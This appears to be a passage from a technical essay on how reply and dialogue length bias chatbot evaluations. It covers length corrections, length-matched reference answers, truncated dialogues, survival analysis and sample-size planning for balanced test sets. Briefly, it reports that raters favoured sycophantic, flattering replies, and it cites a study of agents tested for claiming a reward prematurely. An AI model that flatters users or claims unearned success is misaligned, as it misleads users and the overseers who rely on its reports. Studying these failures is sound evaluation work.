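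Adjusting for length can raise the scores of models that write little as much as it lowers those of wordy ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3 Instant, with replies of 1,724 characters, rises from 47.9 to 49.6 on the main HealthBench, while GPT-5.1 Instant, with replies of 2,208 characters, falls from 50.8 to 49.6. The adjustment turns a 2.9-point gap into a tie. It assumes that GPT-5.3 Instant would have scored higher with longer replies, which may not be true if it had nothing useful to add.

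The rates may also be wrong for other developers' models, since OpenAI estimated them on its own models. Some developers don't use the correction for their headline results. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model with the highest unadjusted score on the hard subset among the models compared. Training raised the score from 23.80 to 51.48 in the mode where the model reasons before answering. At a rate of 3.92, about 3,500 extra characters per reply would cancel the gain, so readers need to know how long the replies are to interpret the gain.

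### Length as a covariate in PRISM-X

A regression can also show how much of an apparent preference for a model is a preference for longer replies. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four chatbots that each answered their opening message. One was Llama 3.1 8B with its standard training. Two were versions of that model that the researchers had trained further on ratings from an earlier study. One of these used everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned each person's preferences. The fourth was a Llama model with information about the participant in its prompt.

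Each additional 100 characters in the first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. In the table, the last two columns are a rough calculation from this figure and the average lengths:

| Chatbot | Mean length of first reply | Odds of being chosen, relative to standard Llama | Odds expected from length alone | Odds left after dividing by that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 355 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
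| Trained on pooled ratings | 355 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 262 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Standard Llama | 306 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When Kirk and colleagues added length to their own regressions, the results followed the same pattern. The individually trained model kept a significant advantage, the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings shrank more, and the penalty for the prompted model was no longer significant in participants' choices and rankings. The main problem with putting personal information in the prompt seems to be that it made the replies shorter. Without the adjustment, an evaluator might have concluded that it made them worse.

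The extra training made the replies longer, so length is a mediator here. The adjusted odds therefore help show what the training changed besides length, but the raw odds better predict which model people will choose.

### When longer replies are more complete

The main objection to all these corrections is that longer replies may contain more of what the user needs, in which case a correction removes real quality. PRISM-X provides some evidence for this. With length held constant, the strongest predictor of a high rating was specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content. Each step on a ten-point specificity scale was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher on a 100-point scale. Specific replies also tended to be longer. But so did replies with excessive agreement and flattery, and participants rated those higher too, by 2.25 points per step on the sycophancy scale. A correction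 based only on the number of characters therefore can't separate useful detail from sycophancy.

How much a correction penalizes completeness depends on its design. With a common rate, like the one on HealthBench, extra text can still raise the score. If 1,500 more characters on HealthBench Professional add 10 points, the score rises by 5.6 after the deduction. If they add nothing, it falls by 4.4. To raise the corrected score, extra text has to add more points than it typically did in the calibration runs. This standard is reasonable if typical extra text is padding, but too strict if some of it was useful to clinicians, because the deduction also cancels the points for the useful text.

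The AlpacaEval regression can be harsher because it estimates a separate length effect, *φ*<sub>*m*</sub>, for each model. If a model's longer replies win because they are more complete, its *φ*<sub>*m*</sub> is high, and setting the length term to zero removes most of that gain. A model that pads its replies without improving its results has a *φ*<sub>*m*</sub> near zero and loses almost nothing. The penalty that guards against cut-off answers reduces this problem only slightly because Dubois and colleagues kept it weak.

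Training experiments suggest that some extra text is dispensable but that a crude penalty cuts the wrong parts. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two open models to write better answers and tested them on benchmarks that included the hard-prompt and creative-writing parts of Arena-Hard-v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These are the results for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B:

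| What the training rewarded | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average tokens over three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| Quality, with a bonus for brevity only among better answers | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 |
| Quality rescaled for length (GR³) | 17.1 | 45.5 | 2,824 |
| Quality adjusted for length (GRLC) | 20.1 | 42.5 | 2,877 |

All three methods with a length adjustment cut token use by about a third, but only the first had little effect on quality. The token counts include the model's reasoning before the answer, so the answers may have shrunk by less.

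Weng and colleagues also found that length matters most when answers are close in quality. With finely graded scores, one method's length adjustment reversed whether training encouraged or discouraged an answer in 11.73% of cases, compared with 0.30% with two-value scores. The same is likely in model rankings, where deducting one or two points can reorder models with similar scores but not those far apart.

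Evaluators usually answer this objection by publishing raw and adjusted scores together. OpenAI publishes both with the mean length, so readers who think the adjustment rate is too high can apply their own or calculate the rate at which two models would tie. If one model is ahead on both scores, as Astra is on HealthBench Professional, readers don't need to decide how much the extra text is worth. If the two scores rank the models differently, the order is uncertain, and an evaluator can have specialists check whether the longer replies contain something users need, or ask all the models for short replies and score those, as Pombal and colleagues did with therapy conversations.

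### Applying a correction to whole dialogues

Most of these corrections are based on single replies. Dubois and colleagues tested theirs only on fairly simple English instructions, and the HealthBench deduction depends only on the length of the final reply. Applying the same figures to an entire conversation can give absurd results. On HealthBench Professional, ten replies of 2,000 characters each would lose nothing individually, but they would lose 53 points if treated as one text of 20,000 characters.

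Correcting only for the length of the final reply avoids this but ignores the earlier replies. A chatbot that writes four very long replies and then a short one gets the same adjustment as one that was concise throughout. Correcting for average reply length includes the earlier replies but not the number of turns. Total length reflects both, but a single coefficient for it can hide opposite effects of reply length and number of turns.

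In PRISM-X, length had a much smaller effect over whole conversations than in first replies. After the first reply, participants continued talking to all four chatbots for at least two minutes and could send each as many messages as they liked. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a chatbot's odds of being ranked first by 1.15 over the whole conversation, compared with 1.57 for the first reply. The two further-trained models wrote 297 more characters per conversation than the other two. This difference would multiply their odds of being ranked first by 3.8 at the first-reply rate and by 1.5 at the whole-conversation rate. Their odds were actually 1.6 to 1.7 times those of standard Llama, so correcting for length at the first-reply rate would have turned a clear advantage into a large deficit.

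Even the rate of 1.15 may not measure the effect of length on preference. Kirk and colleagues note that people may talk longer to a chatbot they already like. Correcting for length would then penalize a chatbot for being liked. They therefore relied on the first reply, whose length could not yet depend on the participant's response to the chatbot.

Setting a length difference to zero also means something different for a dialogue than for a single instruction. We can easily imagine the same answer to a single instruction in fewer words. But in the ThoughtTrace example about Paris, a shorter first reply might have made the user's second message unnecessary. The shorter dialogue would then have different user messages, and the regression can only estimate its score from dialogues about other tasks.

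To correct the scores of whole dialogues for length, an evaluator could repeat the HealthBench calibration by running the same chatbots on the same tasks at several verbosity settings and scoring the complete conversations. The resulting rate would include the effect of longer replies on what users write next. Each kind of task would need its own estimate, since the rates for the four versions of HealthBench range from 0.20 to 3.92 points per 500 characters.

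## Building an evaluation set with length under control

Corrections estimate what scores would have been at another length. Evaluators who haven't run their test yet can instead match lengths between two replies, between two dialogues or across the whole set. But each kind of matching may change what the test measures.

### Matching replies by length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, rebuilt AlpacaEval so that a reply competes only with a reference answer of similar length. They assume that the quality a judge sees in a reply *z* to an instruction *x* has two parts:

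quality(*z* | *x*) ∝ desirability(*z* | *x*) + information mass(*z* | *x*).

Desirability is how likely the judge is to accept the reply. By definition, it doesn't depend on length, but on qualities such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, which the researchers estimate with a statistical measure called conditional entropy. It grows as replies get longer.

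Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of information in a reply separately from the effect of its other qualities. Pasting GPT-4's reply three times in a row made it longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Biased, illogical or toxic replies with about as much information as the original also lost. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed replies beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. The researchers conclude that length raises win rates mainly by adding information.

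The two parts are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because length can affect both. The researchers count replies full of unrelated details as undesirable, and when very long replies do worse, they attribute it to reduced desirability.

The AdapAlpaca benchmark has five reference answers to each instruction, all written by GPT-4, with one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. It compares a 150-word reply with the reference from the lowest band and a 450-word reply with the one from the middle band. The original AlpacaEval instead uses fixed references, which average 364 words.

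To check the results, 25 people who work with language models compared the same pairs as the GPT-4 judge. The table gives win rates for GPT-4's own replies under three prompts. The third prompt is a request for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

| Prompt | People, ordinary reference | Judge, ordinary reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
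|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The judge's raw win rates differ from the human ones by an average of 4.3 points with the ordinary reference and about 1 point with matched references. This is good evidence that matching reduces the effect of the judge's length bias.

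However, changing the reference replies also changes what the win rate measures. When people judged the same concise replies, the win rate was 10.8% against GPT-4's usual replies and 29.6% against other fairly short replies. A company deciding whether to make its chatbot more concise needs the first figure.

The same distinction weakens the researchers' criticism of the length-controlled win rate. They find that it differs by an average of 16.4 points from human choices between replies of unequal length. But it estimates the win rate at equal length, so the human results with matched references are a fairer standard, and the gap from those is 5.7 points. The largest remaining gap is for the third prompt. The regression shows no improvement over GPT-4's ordinary replies, but people still chose the new reply 58.9% of the time, so the regression may have removed some real quality.

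### Differences that remain within a band

The matched references vary in strength as well as length. This table shows how often the judge preferred each set of references to GPT-4's ordinary answers:

| Band | Mean length | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 71.2% |
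| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 67.0% |

A 199-word reply is compared with a reference from the weakest set, while a 201-word reply is compared with a much stronger and usually much longer one. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's win rate by keeping its replies just under 200 words. Chatbots whose replies fall in different length bands are also compared with different references, so their win rates are not directly comparable.

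Bands of equal width are also too wide for short replies. A 40-word reply is compared with references that average 146 words, more than three times its length, while in the top band the longer text can be at most 1.25 times as long as the shorter one. This may partly explain why GPT-4's concise replies still lose about 70% of comparisons with matched references that GPT-4 also wrote, though the request for concision may also have removed something useful. Bands that double in width, such as 50–100, 100–200 and 200–400 words, would limit the ratio to two.

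Hu and colleagues used their benchmark to study direct preference optimization, a training method in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the largest model they tested, the method lengthened the average reply from 184 to 267 words and raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the ordinary reference. Against references matched for length, the gain was 7.0 points. For the smallest model, matching reduced the gain from 4.7 points to 3.2. Most of the improvement therefore remained even when longer replies had to beat longer references.

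### Cutting dialogues to the same length

Whole dialogues are harder to match in length because they contain many messages. *BotChat* (2023) tested how well 14 language models imitate human conversation. Each model continued 547 human dialogues from their first two messages, writing both sides until each dialogue had 16 messages. GPT-4 then judged whether an AI had taken part.

In one test, the judge saw a generated dialogue next to the human original. The 222 originals had only 4 to 15 messages, 7.4 on average, so the judge could have identified the generated dialogues by their length. The researchers prevented this by cutting each generated dialogue to the length of its original.

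After the cut, GPT-4's dialogues passed as more human in 26.4% of pairs and lost in 26.8%, and the rest were ties. Three open models came close to this result. But when full dialogues were judged one at a time, GPT-4 passed as human more than 65% of the time, compared with 55% for Vicuna-13B and 36% for InternLM-20B, two of those three models. The cut had removed an average of 8.6 of each model's 14 messages, including those where the weaker models failed most often.

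Head-to-head comparisons between models show the same pattern. GPT-4's rating was 7 points higher than Vicuna-13B's with 8 messages and 54 points higher with 16. On the scale used, the wider gap raises GPT-4's expected win rate from 51% to 58%. Qwen-14B ranked above Vicuna-7B with 8 messages and slightly below it with 16.

Cutting dialogues to the same number of messages still leaves large differences in the amount of text. GPT-4's messages averaged 31 tokens and Claude 2's averaged 197, although the prompt recommended fewer than 60 words. A dialogue cut off in the middle may also look unnatural next to a complete human one.

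Cutting dialogues short misleads most when their quality shows only at the end. Suppose chatbot A asks questions for four exchanges and solves 80% of problems in the fifth, while chatbot B solves 50% in the second and none later. If evaluators cut every dialogue after three exchanges, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Evaluators should therefore measure success on complete dialogues and use shorter cuts of the same dialogues, like those in the medical consultations, to see how the judgment changes as the dialogue continues.

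### Measuring how long a chatbot lasts

Evaluators can estimate how long a chatbot lasts before it fails, instead of choosing one length. In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) had chatbots talk to each other and mixed these conversations with human ones. Crowdworkers read only the first two, three or five exchanges (one message from each speaker), then labeled each speaker as human or bot, or said they were unsure. For a collection of shorter dialogues, they read the first one, two or three exchanges.

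Different people judged each cut of a conversation, so nobody's opinion of the short version could influence their judgment of the long one. The researchers had first tried letting crowdworkers reveal the conversation message by message and decide when they were sure, with a penalty for waiting. They dropped this method because some people always decided after the first exchange and others revealed everything before deciding.

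A chatbot won a comparison if its label was more human than its opponent's, with "unsure" ranking between "human" and "bot". These are the results for four chatbots on everyday conversations:

| | 2 exchanges: win rate, judged human | 3 exchanges: win rate, judged human | 5 exchanges: win rate, judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75%, 30% | 75%, 34% | 81%, 22% |
| BERT-Rank | 60%, 22% | 64%, 21% | 70%, 15% |
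| Sequence-to-sequence model | 46%, 20% | 39%, 17% | 34%, 11% |
| Small, barely trained model | 16%, 11% | 20%, 11% | 13%, 4% |
| Ties | 72% | 75% | 81% |

Longer conversations separate the chatbots more clearly when judges pick a winner, but judges pick one less often because they more often recognize both speakers as bots. With 45 conversations per pair of chatbots and two judgments of each conversation at each length, only about 25 judgments per pair produce a winner after two exchanges, and about 17 after five. A very long test can therefore be as uninformative as a very short one if judges recognize every chatbot as a bot.

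Deriu and colleagues combined the three lengths with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death. Here the event is a judge spotting the bot. The survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that a bot has not been spotted after *t* exchanges.

A judgment doesn't show exactly when a bot was detected. If a judge labels a speaker as a bot after five exchanges, the speaker gave itself away somewhere between the first and the fifth, which statisticians call an interval-censored observation. If the judge answers "human" or "unsure", detection would have taken more than five exchanges, but nobody knows how many more, so the observation is right-censored.

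The researchers then found the survival curve that makes all these observations most likely. The curve can't rise, since a bot that has been spotted stays spotted. Suppose 100 people judge a bot at each length, and 60 fail to spot it after two exchanges, 64 after three and 40 after five. The rise from 60 to 64 must be chance, so the best-fitting curve averages the two and gives 62%, 62% and 40%.

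The survival curves ranked the chatbots in the same order as the win rates, except for two chatbots in one collection that were too close to separate. The researchers also examined why bots were spotted, using the Cox model, a regression that estimates how a characteristic changes the risk of an event. Sensible replies were associated with longer survival for many of the bots, while the specificity of replies mostly made no clear difference. This method measures how human a chatbot seems, so a useful assistant that openly says it is an AI would fail immediately.

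Newer studies apply survival analysis to errors, whose timing is known. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studies conversations of up to eight turns under adversarial pressure. It treats a model's first wrong answer as the event and right-censors conversations that end without one. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, 2026) applies the same approach to 84,540 simulated 20-step runs in which agents had to resist claiming a reward early.

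When the time of each failure is known, the usual estimate of the survival function is the Kaplan–Meier formula,

*S*(*t*) = Π<sub>*i* ≤ *t*</sub> (1 − *d*<sub>*i*</sub> / *n*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of dialogues still running without a failure at exchange *i* and *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number that fail there. Suppose 100 dialogues begin, 10 fail in the first exchange, and 20 other users then leave. Of the 70 that remain, 7 fail in the second exchange. The estimate is *S*(2) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so 19% of dialogues would have failed within two exchanges if nobody had left. Simply counting failures gives 17%, because it treats the 20 users who left as if they had finished a second exchange successfully.

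The formula assumes that dialogues that ended early would have faced the same risk as those that continued. This assumption is reasonable when a test stops every dialogue after a fixed number of turns, but doubtful for real users, who may leave because they can tell that the chatbot is about to fail.

### Balancing a set

An evaluator can also choose items so that length is unrelated to the other things that affect scores. Researchers have balanced dialogue data in several ways, but not always by length.

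In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues trained a metric called ADEM to predict human ratings of replies on Twitter. They sorted the training replies into bins by word count and rating, then drew extra examples from some bins so that ADEM couldn't use length to predict the rating. This balanced reply length in the training data but not in the test set, and it did not balance conversation length.

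Lowe and colleagues' reason for the balancing is also unclear. They write that people tend to rate shorter replies higher, but they support this with a correlation of 0.27 between length and rating, which would mean that longer replies scored higher. They also found that ADEM's scores did not clearly depend on whether a reply was close in length to the reference answer, but this does not show whether ADEM favors short or long replies. They suggest removing information about length from the model in future work.

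Balancing by rating makes sense for training a metric but not for choosing test dialogues. A test set with equal numbers of good and bad replies at every length would hide any real relation between length and quality. It should instead be balanced on things fixed before the chatbot replies, such as the type of task.

Ou, Lu and colleagues (2023) controlled several characteristics of the dialogues and questions in *DialogBench*, but not dialogue length. They had GPT-4 write dialogues with multiple-choice questions for 12 tasks. They spread the dialogues over 20 subject areas, added unfriendly speakers because GPT-4 rarely wrote any, and randomized the position of the correct answer. In some prompts, they also asked for answer options of similar length, so that a model couldn't simply pick the longest.

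The prompts asked for at least 10 turns, counting a message from each speaker as one turn, but the averages for the 12 tasks range from 6.39 to 9.11. Asking a model for a certain length is evidently not enough, so evaluators need to count the turns afterwards and replace dialogues that miss the target.

The uneven lengths would distort a comparison of scores by dialogue length, but not comparisons between models, which were all tested on the same dialogues. Summarization has the longest dialogues, and natural language inference, which tests whether one statement follows from another, has the shortest. In English, GPT-4 scored 92.4% on summarization and 82.8% on inference, so long dialogues could look easier only because of the task.

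### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two chatbots on short, medium and long dialogues. There are four types of task: factual questions, travel planning, revising code and customer complaints. With 50 dialogues for each combination of length and task, the set has 3 × 4 × 50 = 600 dialogues:

| | Short | Medium | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
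| Travel planning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Revising code | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Customer complaints | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |

The evaluator defines the bands by the number of user messages in a script, which the chatbots can't change. Every band has the same mix of tasks, so a difference between bands can't come from long dialogues containing more code, though it could still come from harder code. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can write 200 tasks and give each one at all three lengths, spreading the same requirements over more messages in the longer versions, as in Laban and colleagues' comparison of concatenated and gradually revealed instructions.

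To see whether 200 dialogues per band are enough, suppose that one chatbot succeeds 70% of the time and the other 60%. If each gets its own random sample of dialogues, the number needed per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

A slightly more exact formula gives 356. With 200 dialogues per chatbot, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 56%.

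Giving both chatbots the same dialogues reduces this number, because some tasks are easy for both and others are hard for both. Those tasks then add no noise to the comparison. Suppose the results in one band are:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 53% | 17% |
| A fails | 7% | 23% |

A succeeds on 70% of dialogues and B on 60%, as before. Only the 24% of dialogues where one succeeds and the other fails (17% where A succeeds and 7% where B does) affect the difference. The variance of the difference for a single dialogue is 0.17 + 0.07 − 0.1² = 0.23, compared with 0.45 for separate samples. The evaluator now needs about 7.84 × 0.23 / 0.1² = 180 dialogues, so the 200 in each band are enough. They would be too few if the chatbots disagreed on more than about 26% of dialogues.

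*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison generally, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found that unpaired designs increased the variance in nearly all the cases it tested. If both chatbots' scores have variance *σ*² and correlation *ρ*, the variance of the difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that people who multiply one chatbot's variance by 1 − *ρ* lose the factor of 2 and plan for half as many items as they need. Three of the five tools it examined make this mistake easy.

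The design gives less precise estimates for parts of the set. With the same variance, the standard error of A's lead is 3.4 points in one length band and 6.8 points in one combination of band and task. Each combination has 50 dialogues, enough to reliably detect only leads of about 19 points or more, so the 12 combinations are useful for balance but not for separate conclusions. To show that A's lead is larger in long dialogues than in short ones, the two leads would have to differ by about 13 points if the bands contained unrelated tasks, but usually by less if they contained the same tasks.

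Balancing the lengths also makes a single score for ordinary use less precise. If 80% of real dialogues are short, 15% medium and 5% long, the overall score should use these weights. The 600 dialogues then give about the same precision as 300 drawn at random from real use, because the 200 short ones get 80% of the weight. But a random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 long dialogues, too few to measure how the chatbots perform on them.

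Running each chatbot several times on each task reduces the noise from its answers varying between runs, but not the noise from having chosen these 200 tasks rather than others. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) allows for several answers from each model to each question.

### What to report

The evaluator should first report how they measured length, including what counts as a turn, which tokenizer they used and which part of the dialogue they measured. They should also report what determined the length of the dialogues and when they chose the boundaries between length bands.

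In the worked design, the result for one length band could be reported as: "On 200 long dialogues, 50 for each type of task, with 15 to 20 user messages each, A succeeded on 70% and B on 60%, a difference of 10 points (95% interval 3.4 to 16.6)." The interval should be calculated from the paired differences. An overall score should be reported with the weights used to compute it.

If the same task appears at several lengths, the overall interval has to account for this, because 600 dialogues based on 200 tasks are not 600 independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions. Here the evaluator would draw 200 tasks at random with replacement, keep all three versions of each, recalculate the scores, and repeat this many times to see how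 much the scores vary. The paper cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Chatbots can write very different amounts even when the number of user messages is fixed. A table of scores should therefore include each chatbot's mean and median reply length, and the number of dialogues that reached a cap or ended early. If the evaluator truncated dialogues or matched them with references of similar length, the table should also show the results for complete dialogues and for a reference not matched for length.

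Finally, the evaluator can publish one row per dialogue with its task, band, message count, token count and score for each chatbot. Readers can then move the band boundaries, apply weights that fit their own users, and check whether the same chatbot wins.
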